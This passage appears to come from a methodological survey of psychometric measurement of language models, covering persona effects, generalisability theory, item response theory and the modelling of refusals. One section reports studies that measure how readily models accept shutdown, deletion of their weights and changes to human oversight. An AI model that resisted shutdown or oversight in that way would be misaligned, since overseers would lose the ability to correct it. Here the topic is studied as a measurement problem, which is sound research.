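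Larger models may well follow personas better, but the study's design also favoured the persona, because the descriptions specified the trait that the questionnaire measured. Average scores ran from 1.2 for the low persona to 29.0 for the high one. The study also varied only the description of the persona, not the instructions or option symbols, which had the largest effects in Schwager and colleagues' experiment. Even so, the moderate persona averaged 15.1 with one description and 21.1 with another. This six-point difference is small beside the gap between the low and high personas, but it is a large error in an estimate of the moderate persona's score.

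Like the bias share, the artifact share is a ratio, so researchers can lower it by choosing more extreme personas, or raise it by choosing more varied prompts, without changing the model. They should therefore report the size of each effect in scale points next to its share.

Different methods of measurement can also agree closely, at least when the prompt assigns distinct personas. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compares three ways of measuring six characteristics of assigned personas. Scores for the same characteristic from different methods had an average correlation of 0.73 on the main set of personas and 0.69 and 0.61 on two other sets.

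### Generalisability theory

*Generalisability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this reasoning to reliability. It treats a score as one draw from all the measurements a researcher would have accepted as equivalent. *Facets* are the conditions that could have been different, such as the wording of the prompt, the occasion or the whole instrument. Researchers first estimate how much each facet and each interaction contributes to the variance of the scores, then use those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more prompts, instruments or repeats.

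Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show how ordinary reliability checks can miss errors. Three simulated models rate 120 short texts under four equivalent prompts, five times each. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same prompt agree almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.93, but the coefficient for generalising from a single rating to other models and prompts is only 0.74. A model that overrates a particular text does so on every run, so repeating the prompt doesn't reveal the error. Kishore chose the variances, so these numbers don't describe any real model, but errors can go undetected in the same way in any survey that repeats one prompt.

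### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

Hung used the theory to investigate a disagreement about AI preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models' preferences are coherent. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and similar outcomes. They found meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off, and no detectable trade-off behaviour in 26. The two studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflicting results.

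Hung put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models, five times with each of these instruments:

| Instrument | Task for the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two states of the world, in Mazeika and colleagues' wording | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points despite a cost whose intensity rises in numbers | Level at which the model stops |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with the intensity in words | Level at which the model stops |
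| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predict its own choice between two outcomes | Utility |

Because these scores have different units, Hung standardised them separately for each combination of model and instrument. This removes any overall difference between models, so the analysis concerns only a model's *profile*, meaning which outcomes it accepts more readily than others. The variance for the five models with complete scores divides as follows:

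| Source | Variance | Share of total | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | A ranking common to all models and instruments |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's own preferences, stable across instruments |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Shifts that one instrument produces in all models |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | A model's own preferences that change with the instrument |
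| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between repeated measurements |

Hung's main result compares the two components that distinguish one model's profile from another's:

$$\frac{0.1963}{0.0279+0.1963}=0.876.$$

In Hung's study, 87.6 per cent of the model-specific signal changed with the instrument. Estimation error would make this figure greater than zero even if the instrument had no effect, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model kept one profile across all five instruments. The simulated figures averaged 27.8 per cent, 95 per cent of them were below about 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 44.2 per cent. Estimation error alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the 87.6 per cent.

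As with the bias share, a high percentage could mean that the five models have similar preferences. But the ranking the models have in common also depended heavily on the instrument. The same calculation for the two components that do not involve the model gives 0.3124/(0.1883 + 0.3124), or 62 per cent.

### Why more instruments help more than more repeats

The *generalisability coefficient* predicts how much of the variance in the models' measured profiles would reappear with new instruments and new repeats. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats of each, it is

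$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo}+\sigma^2_{mio}/n_i+\sigma^2_{e}/(n_i n_r)},$$

where $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the model × outcome component, $\sigma^2_{mio}$ is the component that also involves the instrument, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between repeats. For Hung's design of five instruments and five repeats,

$$G=\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.1963/5+0.3279/25}=0.348.$$

Adding instruments shrinks both error terms, whereas adding repeats shrinks only the last one. Doubling the number of repeats to ten raises the coefficient to 0.378. Doubling the number of instruments instead raises it to 0.516, although both designs measure each model and outcome fifty times. In the table below, the last column follows from setting the repeat term to zero, and the others are Hung's projections:

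| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.850 |

No number of repeats can bring a single instrument above 0.124. Yet its results may look reliable to the researcher who uses it. If the claim covers only that instrument, the instrument-specific preferences count as signal, and the coefficient for five repeats becomes

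$$\frac{0.0279+0.1963}{0.0279+0.1963+0.3279/5}=0.77.$$

On average, a model's profile repeats fairly well on the same instrument, but hardly any of it carries over to another. Both coefficients are correct, because one measures repeatability within an instrument and the other measures agreement between instruments.

Real data from models used as essay markers also show the limits of repetition. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), nine of twelve model judges needed one score per essay to reach the usual standard of repeatability, and the other three needed two. Their scores still contained errors specific to each judge, which more repeats would have measured more precisely but not removed. Equivalent prompts can similarly shift the results of simulated surveys. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test whose conclusion should stay the same across such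 prompts.

Hung projects that a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. That number is a rough guide, because the formula assumes that new instruments will resemble a random sample of possible ones, and some of Hung's five were closely related. Averaged over all eight models, the outcome profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps at 0.86. The correlations between forced choice and the ramps were 0.01 and −0.29. A researcher who used 38 variations on forced choice would therefore learn much less than the projection implies.

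### Oversight generalised, but most outcomes did not

The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for questions about human oversight, so the instruments ranked the models similarly by their willingness to accept a change in oversight. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) also had fairly high coefficients. Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. A zero means that these five instruments could not detect a stable difference between the models, not that the models are indifferent to the outcome.

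The figure for oversight depends on differences among only five models and is the highest of 15 estimates, so a new study would probably find a somewhat lower one. High generalisability would not prove validity, since all the instruments might share a bias. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making every model reward longer texts, and the coefficient counted this consistent error as signal. Similarly, developers might train some models more than others to speak well of human oversight, and the resulting differences could appear in every format without revealing anything further about the models' preferences.

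Standardising the scores gave nearly constant sets of answers the same spread as informative ones. Nearly all of Gemini's exchange-rate answers were zero, so its few other answers count heavily in the analysis. Hung also had to write the favourable version of the verbal ramp, because the original study had only an unfavourable one. If that wording accidentally reversed the scale, that would explain why the verbal ramp correlated negatively with forced choice. Neither problem alone can explain the main result. Removing any one instrument left the instrument-dependent share between 81.3 and 93.4 per cent, and removing any one model left it between 78.4 and 92.5 per cent.

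Hung used one wording per instrument, so part of the apparent effect of the instrument may come from its particular wording. Schwager and colleagues varied the wording but used only agreement items. Separating the effects of instrument and wording would require testing several wordings of each instrument in the same experiment.

### Coherent preferences within one instrument

Mazeika and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that fixed answers can reveal orderly preferences. They tested whether models' choices among 500 outcomes contained cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1 per cent of the tested triples in the largest. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the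 procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

Position bias cannot produce such a ranking, because Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders. Position mattered mainly when the options were about equally attractive, as in the investment choices described earlier. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was option A, but it always preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000.

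Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks also limit how far Schwager and colleagues' result extends to larger models. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels, typing errors, rephrased questions and long passages of unrelated programming text. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve when outcomes differ as much as saving a child and receiving a parrot, just as it is when personas are extreme.

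Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the forced-choice format but had the model choose for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across these contexts and a neutral one, rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. In a related test of country preferences with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant shift in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rephrasing the question produced one in 3 of 30. Checks that only rephrase the question can therefore make preferences look more stable than they would be in use.

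This evidence makes it hard to dismiss large models' forced choices as noise or a habit of picking one letter. It does not conflict with Hung's finding, because the coherence tests used only one instrument, and a model can rank outcomes consistently in one format but differently in another. Mazeika and colleagues did compare forced choices with answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well short of full agreement, but it shows that some preferences carry over from forced choices to free text.

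### Rigid scoring and apparent sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with right answers, using 12 prompt templates. When multiple-choice answers were scored in the usual way, by comparing the probabilities of the options (as in a first-token readout), Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a carefully written scoring program gave results about as stable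 as the model judge's, so the instability comes from rigid scoring rather than from automatic scoring in general.

The objection applies most directly to Schwager and colleagues, who used the type of readout that Hua and colleagues criticise. Their artifact shares may differ for written answers, especially in the Ministral models. The objection is weaker for Qwen3-8B, which put almost all its probability on the allowed options. It hardly affects Hung's results, because Hung scored written replies and the five remaining models nearly always gave a valid answer.

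Hua and colleagues' results may also not carry over to attitudes. A science question has a correct answer, which can keep a model's replies consistent across templates, but a question about licences for AI models does not. Even on the factual questions, individual answers changed while the averages stayed stable. When people checked a sample of the replies, only 73 per cent of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates. Gains and losses on the other questions largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy, but such changes cannot cancel out when a survey uses a single question to measure a model's position on an issue.

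## Using item response theory to separate knowledge from answering habits

When questions have right answers, researchers usually report accuracy, the share that a model gets right. But accuracy also depends on lucky guesses, unreadable replies and a tendency to choose option C. *Item response theory* (IRT) tries to separate these effects from knowledge by modelling the probability of each answer from properties of the respondent and the question. It was developed for school and ability tests and took its modern form in the 1960s. Researchers now fit it to tables with a row for each language model, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer.

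### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version, the Rasch model, describes each respondent by one number, its ability $\theta$, and each item by one number, its difficulty $b$. The probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(\theta-b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A respondent whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88 per cent if it is two units above. The units are *logits*, logarithms of the odds of a right answer. Ability is a *latent trait*, which researchers estimate from the answers because they can't observe it directly.

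Under the Rasch model, the number of questions a respondent gets right contains all the information its answers give about its ability, so it doesn't matter which questions those were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, gives this property as one reason for the model's special status in measurement. The property holds only if every question separates strong respondents from weak ones equally well.

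The two-parameter model drops that requirement by giving each item a *discrimination* $a$, which controls how steeply the probability rises with ability:

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

If two respondents with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 answer an item of difficulty 0, their chances of a right answer are 44 and 56 per cent when the item's discrimination is 0.5, and 22 and 78 per cent when it is 2.5. Right answers to highly discriminating items therefore count for more. *Position* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores mean, points out that two language models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates as a result. The extra weight is an advantage only if the item separates models by knowledge. If strong models follow a strict answer format and weak ones don't, the items on which the format matters most may have the highest discrimination.

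The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ for guessing:

$$P(\text{right})=c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

With four options and blind guessing, $c$ is 0.25. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 62.5 per cent chance of answering correctly, because it guesses right a quarter of the time when it would otherwise have failed. This floor, $c$, is a property of the item, so it is the same for every respondent. A language model that always chooses C when it doesn't know the answer breaks this assumption, because its chance of being right on those items is 100 per cent when the answer is C and zero otherwise.

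Bock's *nominal response model*, published in 1972, gives every option its own curve. Option $k$ of an item has a slope $a_k$ and an intercept $c_k$ (unrelated to the guessing floor), and a respondent chooses it with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{a_k\theta+c_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{a_l\theta+c_l}}.$$

Suppose the question about the year in which the EU's AI Act entered into force has slopes of −0.5, 0, 1 and −0.5 for 2022 to 2025, and intercepts of 0, 1, 0 and −1. The model then gives these probabilities:

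| Ability | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (right) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 41% | 41% | 2% | 15% |
| 0 | 20% | 53% | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 70% | 1% |

Models choose the wrong answer 2023 more often as ability rises from −2 to 0 and less often above 0, as one might expect if models that know something about the Act tend to choose it. An answer of 2022 is stronger evidence of low ability than an answer of 2023, but right-or-wrong scoring gives both a 0.

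### Fixing the scale and checking the assumptions

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so researchers have to choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty or the average ability. In the two-parameter model they also have to choose a unit, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves the probabilities unchanged too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, gave a reference group of models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's mean. Researchers can compare it with an ability of 1 from another study only if the two studies share items or respondents.

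All these models also assume *local independence*, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, getting one item right does not change the chance of getting another right. Asking every question in a fresh conversation does not guarantee this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that the concern is any factor besides ability that affects several answers, rather than memory.

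Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found extreme cases in data from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. In one task, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 49 and 51 per cent, so the Rasch model would give them almost the same ability and treat both as moderately able respondents that fail at random, even though anyone with the answer key could predict all their results.

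A single ability must also summarise the subject reasonably well. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, by measuring how much of the variation in answers lay along one dimension. The share was 64 per cent in high school psychology but only 26 per cent in abstract algebra.

Researchers have to estimate how difficult questions are for models from models' answers, because they can't substitute difficulties estimated from people's answers. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 open models questions from American school tests whose item response curves had been estimated from pupils' answers. They compared the probability that each model gave to the right answer with the probability, predicted by the curves, that an average pupil would choose it. The correlations were mostly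 weak. For some fourth-grade history questions they were negative, so models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that pupils found harder.

### Twenty unreadable replies

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions that all have a difficulty of 0. The scoring program can read 80 of the replies, and 64 of those are correct. If the researchers count the unreadable replies as wrong, accuracy is 64 per cent and the estimated ability is

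$$\theta=\ln\frac{0.64}{0.36}=0.58.$$

Dropping the unreadable replies gives an accuracy of 64 out of 80, or 80 per cent, and an ability of $\ln(0.80/0.20)=1.39$. The standard errors of the two ability estimates, 0.21 and 0.28, cover only chance variation in the scored answers, not the uncertainty about the 20 unreadable replies.

Which estimate is better depends on what those 20 replies contain. If the model rambled only when it did not know the answer, 0.58 is the better measure of its knowledge. Dropping the replies is justified if the model would have got them right as often as the others. A researcher who reads them might find 12 right answers in an unexpected form, five wrong answers and three refusals. The model then has 76 right answers, and its ability is 1.15 if refusals count as wrong or 1.29 if they are left out. A more elaborate IRT model can't recover these differences from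 the same table, because the table records each unreadable reply only as a 0 or a blank.

### Asking the same questions in a second format

Reading the replies helps only when they contain an answer, but an experiment can measure how much the format lowers the score even when they don't. Suppose the model originally had to reply with only a letter. The researchers ask the same 100 questions again, let the model answer in its own words, and have people score the text. In both formats, they count every reply without an answer as wrong. The model gets 64 questions right with letters and 78 with text.

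They then add a term $\gamma_f$ for the cost of format $f$ to the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{right})=\sigma(\theta-b-\gamma_f).$$

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the general version, the many-facet Rasch model, which adds terms for conditions that may shift scores. With the penalty for text answers set to zero, the text answers give an ability $\theta$ of $\ln(0.78/0.22)=1.27$. The letter answers give $\theta-\gamma=0.58$, so the penalty $\gamma$ for answering by letter is 0.69 logits. The letter answers alone could not have shown this, because they depend only on the difference between ability and penalty. An ability of 0.58 with no penalty would fit them exactly as well as an ability of 1.27 with a penalty of 0.69.

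The penalty for answering with letters is measured relative to free text, so any failures caused by writing free text still lower the estimated ability. The penalty can also differ between models. Suppose a second model gets 90 questions right with text and 89 with letters, a penalty of only 0.11. If the researchers applied the average penalty of 0.40 to both models, they would correct the first too little and the second too much. They can estimate a separate penalty for each model only if every model answers in both formats.

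Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used a similar design, with languages in place of formats, to test whether models access knowledge about a culture better in its own language or in English. For each of 13 languages, they gave about 80 models culture-specific questions and general questions that need no local knowledge, both in that language and in English. They fitted one Rasch model in which each question had the same difficulty in both languages, but each language model had a separate ability for each language and type of question.

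The models always did better in English on general questions, by an average of 0.79 logits, but the results on culture-specific questions were mixed. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the gap between the local language and English on general questions, which they took to measure proficiency in the language, from the gap on culture-specific ones. In Chinese, the models scored on average 0.44 logits lower than in English on general questions and 0.48 higher on culture-specific ones, a difference of 0.92. The difference favoured the local language in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language, including many where the model's raw score on culture-specific questions was higher in English.

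The calculation depends on translation leaving difficulty unchanged. The general questions were originally in English, and the culture-specific ones were originally in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the culture-specific ones, and both effects increase the apparent knowledge advantage. A loss of 0.3 logits in each direction would produce an apparent advantage of 0.6 even if the models could access the knowledge equally well in both languages. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the English translations and kept only the good ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

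### When an item is harder in one condition

*Differential item functioning* occurs when an item is harder for one group, or under one condition, than for another at equal ability. If all the questions become equally harder in Swahili, models may be less proficient in Swahili. If one question's difficulty increases much more than the rest, something is wrong with that question, such as an awkward translation. The same distinction applies to answer formats, because requiring a single-letter answer might add more difficulty to some questions than to others.

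Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for this with about 100 models and translated versions of two benchmarks. They used MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in each of seven languages. They estimated difficulties separately in each language, so each language had its own scale. To align the scales, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. They then checked whether each remaining item was easier or harder in each other language than in English, relative to the anchors.

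On average, 48.3 per cent of the tested MGSM items and 31.8 per cent of the Global MMLU items shifted significantly in difficulty. The average size of the shift across all tested items was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. If an item becomes 1.14 logits harder, a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly drops to 24 per cent. Swahili had the highest rate of shifted items on Global MMLU, at 69 per cent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63 per cent.

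These results suggest that translating a question can change its difficulty, although increases and decreases partly cancel out when researchers average over many questions. All the tested models were instruction-tuned and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models may be less sensitive to the wording of a translation.

Difficulty was still the most stable property of the items. Dhar and colleagues measured how similarly the MGSM items were ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In the two-parameter model, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. A researcher who reuses items in another language can therefore rely more on their difficulty estimates than on their discrimination estimates, after checking for items that shifted.

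### Combining probabilities with right and wrong answers

Takayama and Shimizu faced a different problem of format. Some leaderboards publish the probability that a model gave to the right option, while others record only whether its answer was right. Their method, *fractional-response IRT*, fits one two-parameter model to both. A probability of 0.7 enters the calculation as seven-tenths of a right answer. If $q$ is the recorded value and $\mu$ is the probability of a right answer under the two-parameter model, each cell of the table contributes

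$$-\big[q\ln\mu+(1-q)\ln(1-\mu)\big]$$

to the total that the fit minimises. When $q$ is 0 or 1, this is the usual formula for right and wrong answers.

Probabilities can make the estimates more precise. In simulations with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong records, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong records. But adding a few models with right-or-wrong records to a group with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first.

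The simulations assumed that both kinds of record have the same average, but in the real data the averages differed. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard with right and wrong answers from Stanford's HELM. For the 22 models that appeared on both leaderboards, the HELM data tended to give higher ability estimates. This can happen because a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.55 on every question averages only 0.55, but gets every question right when software picks the most probable option. When the researchers converted the probabilities into choices in this way, the accuracies came much closer to HELM's.

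The remaining differences varied in size and even in direction between models and subjects, and the two leaderboards used different prompts, so a single format term would not have made their records equivalent. The 22 models on both leaderboards were useful mainly because they revealed this mismatch.

### The LLM Nominal Response Model

In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge from answering habits within a single format. Their LLM Nominal Response Model extends Bock's nominal response model and uses the probabilities a language model assigns to all the options at the first token. They fitted it to 189 language models, with 70 million to 235 billion parameters, and 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks.

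The model starts from a score for each option. For language model $j$, item $i$ and the option in position $k$, the score is

$$u_{jik}=s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j+c_{ik}+\delta_{jk}).$$

As in Bock's model, $a_{ik}\theta_j+c_{ik}$ gives the attraction of the option at ability $\theta_j$. The *sharpness* $s_j$ controls how strongly language model $j$ concentrates its probability on its most probable option. Doubling $s_j$ has the same effect as halving the temperature. So two models that rank the options identically can have the same ability even if one puts much more probability on its top option.

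The *position preference* $\delta_{jk}$ is the language model's tendency to choose the answer in position $k$ regardless of its content. Because the labels always appeared in the same order, the term also includes any tendency to choose a particular letter.

The remaining part describes what a language model does when a question is too hard for it. Each model has a *fallback* pattern $\rho_{jk}$, which might favour C, for example. The weight of the fallback is

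$$G_{ji}=\sigma\big[w_0-\kappa(\theta_j-\tilde b_i)\big],$$

where $\tilde b_i$ is an approximate difficulty calculated from the item's option curves, and $w_0$ and $\kappa$ are constants shared by all models and items. The final probability of each option is proportional to

$$\exp\big[(1-G_{ji})\,u_{jik}+G_{ji}\,\rho_{jk}\big].$$

If $w_0$ were 0 and $\kappa$ were 1, the fallback would have a weight of 0.12 on an item two logits below the language model's ability and 0.88 on an item two logits above it. A language model could then answer easy questions by content and almost always choose C on hard ones. The guessing floor in the three-parameter model can't represent this, because it is the same for every respondent.

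Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the cells in the table at a time, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers. The accuracy of the predictions was:

| Statistical model | Right or wrong | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLM Nominal Response Model | 83.95% | 70.70% |
| Without the fallback | 83.80% | 70.54% |
| Without sharpness | 83.83% | 70.42% |
| Without position preference | 83.82% | 70.56% |
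| Without all three (Bock's model) | 81.61% | 65.67% |
| Four-parameter model | 82.32% | 64.27% |

The four-parameter model adds a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer to the three-parameter model, so even a very able respondent can get a question wrong. It was the best of the models that use only whether each answer is right or wrong.

Removing any one of the three terms lowers accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, but removing all three lowers it by 2.3 points for predicting whether an answer is right and by 5.0 points for predicting which option is chosen. The other terms evidently make up for most of the loss when one is missing. This is fine for prediction, but it means that several mixtures of habits can explain the answers almost equally well, so the estimated position preference of a particular language model may not describe that habit accurately.

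Fei and colleagues compared their ability estimates with ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies to the same prompt. Across 48 models, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.920 for their estimates, 0.885 for the four-parameter model and 0.866 for raw accuracy. Bock's model, which was fitted to the same full probabilities but doesn't model answering habits, reached only 0.766. It probably did worse than raw accuracy because differences in confidence distorted its ability estimates.

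The gain over raw accuracy is about twice the larger of the two standard errors, 0.024, and is based on 48 models. Arena ratings also reflect style and helpfulness, so a higher correlation with them is good evidence that the new ability estimates are useful, but weaker evidence that they measure only knowledge.

The choice of wrong answer contained a lot of information about a model's ability. Fei and colleagues estimated abilities from only the items that each model got wrong, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.943 with those from all the data. They could also reproduce most of the ranking from all 31,554 items using 41 well-chosen items for each new model.

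The item response model does not cover refusals, because Fei and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the allowed options to sum to one before fitting it. With their prompt, only 0.56 per cent of the probability fell outside those options, so this discarded little in their study. For a chat model that usually refuses, a researcher would need a separate model of whether it answers.

### Why one format is not enough

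If the skill of following a format rises with knowledge, even a good formula can't separate the two without a second format. Suppose three language models have true abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the format lowers their performance by 1, 0.5 and 0 logits. Their answers will look exactly like those of models with abilities of −1, 0.5 and 2. The Rasch model fits these answers perfectly, so no test of fit will reveal the problem. The ranking is right, but the estimated gap between the weakest and the strongest is 3 logits instead of 2. A second format that makes no such demand would show these reductions directly.

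Researchers can estimate a language model's preference for certain answer positions from one format because the position of the right answer varies between items. If every right answer were C, a preference for C would look the same as knowledge. Separating the two therefore depends on the design of the test as much as on the statistical model.

Luo and colleagues' data can be used to test whether a statistical correction can replace a second format. They gave 18 open models 2,399 items from four benchmarks. In one version, the software compared the probabilities of the option letters. In another, it showed no letters and compared the probabilities of the full option texts. The researchers then added terms to the letter version for each model's tendency to do better when a particular letter was correct, and ranked the models without that contribution. For the 17 models in the main comparison,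 the correction lowered the rank correlation with the text version from 0.980 to 0.882. The correlation should have risen if the correction had removed the effect of the letters.

This is a small test, and the two rankings were already so similar that a correction had little room to improve them. The text version is also an imperfect standard, because the software added up the log-probabilities of all the words in an option, which favours short options. But the result shows that a correction fitted to one format can move scores away from those in another.

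The choice of correction can greatly change how models rank. In the larger BIG-Bench Hard data, with 1,348 models, Luo and colleagues compared a small Phi-3 model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose totals differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761. When they removed the estimated contribution of the answer key, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places, but only 22 when they let the contribution differ between tasks. Data from one format can't show which of these rankings best reflects knowledge, because an effect tied to the answer "No" might come from a habit or from questions with that answer requiring a different ability.

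### Small panels and related models

Item estimates require enough respondents, but studies of language models usually test few models on many items. The invented survey of attitudes to AI regulation tests only one model, so a researcher could not use its answers to separate the model's position from how easy each statement is to agree with.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that traditional estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for instance because they formed clusters.

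Simple IRT models are often safer with small panels of language models. Dhar and colleagues used each IRT model to pick the most informative half of the items, then checked whether accuracy on that half ranked new language models in the same order as the full test in the same language. On Global MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 for the Rasch model. It was 0.69 for the three-parameter model, about the same as for items picked at random, even though that model usually fitted the original answers better. All the IRT models did well on the mathematics problems, which had no options to guess from.

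Another problem is that related language models are not fully independent respondents. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested 13 models from four families on programming in a game engine. Differences between families accounted for about 76 per cent of the variance in ability, even when the statistical model ignored family membership. The paper's main analysis therefore estimates an ability level for each family and treats its models as variations around that level.

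A standard formula converts correlated respondents into an equivalent number of independent ones. If $k$ respondents have an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine language models that classified how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. These figures don't apply directly to IRT, because models often fail together on hard questions, and the item's difficulty already accounts for that. An IRT analysis is harmed only by errors that remain correlated after accounting for ability and difficulty.

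*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong option. This was more common when the models had the same developer or architecture, and when both were accurate. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

Choosing one model from each family would not necessarily solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65, by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Researchers can check how much their results depend on related models by leaving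 out one family at a time and refitting the item response model. If the question difficulties or the ranking of the remaining models change substantially, the panel is too small or too uniform to support them.

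## Modelling whether a model answers separately from what it answers

The item response models described so far need an answer in every cell of the table, or at least a good reason for leaving a cell blank. A chat model that refuses half the questions supplies neither. A *two-stage model* treats the refusals as data in their own right. Its *answering stage* gives the probability that a call produces a valid answer, and its *content stage* gives the probability of each answer when there is one. For a statement with two options, the simplest version is

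$$P(\text{answers})=\sigma(\xi-d), \qquad P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{answers})=\sigma(\theta-b).$$

Here $\xi$ is the language model's readiness to answer, $d$ is how strongly the statement discourages an answer, $\theta$ is the model's position on the subject and $b$ is how hard the statement is to agree with. If $\xi-d$ is 1 and $\theta-b$ is 2, the model answers 73 per cent of the time and agrees in 88 per cent of its answers. In 100 calls, there would be about 27 refusals, 64 agreements and 9 disagreements.

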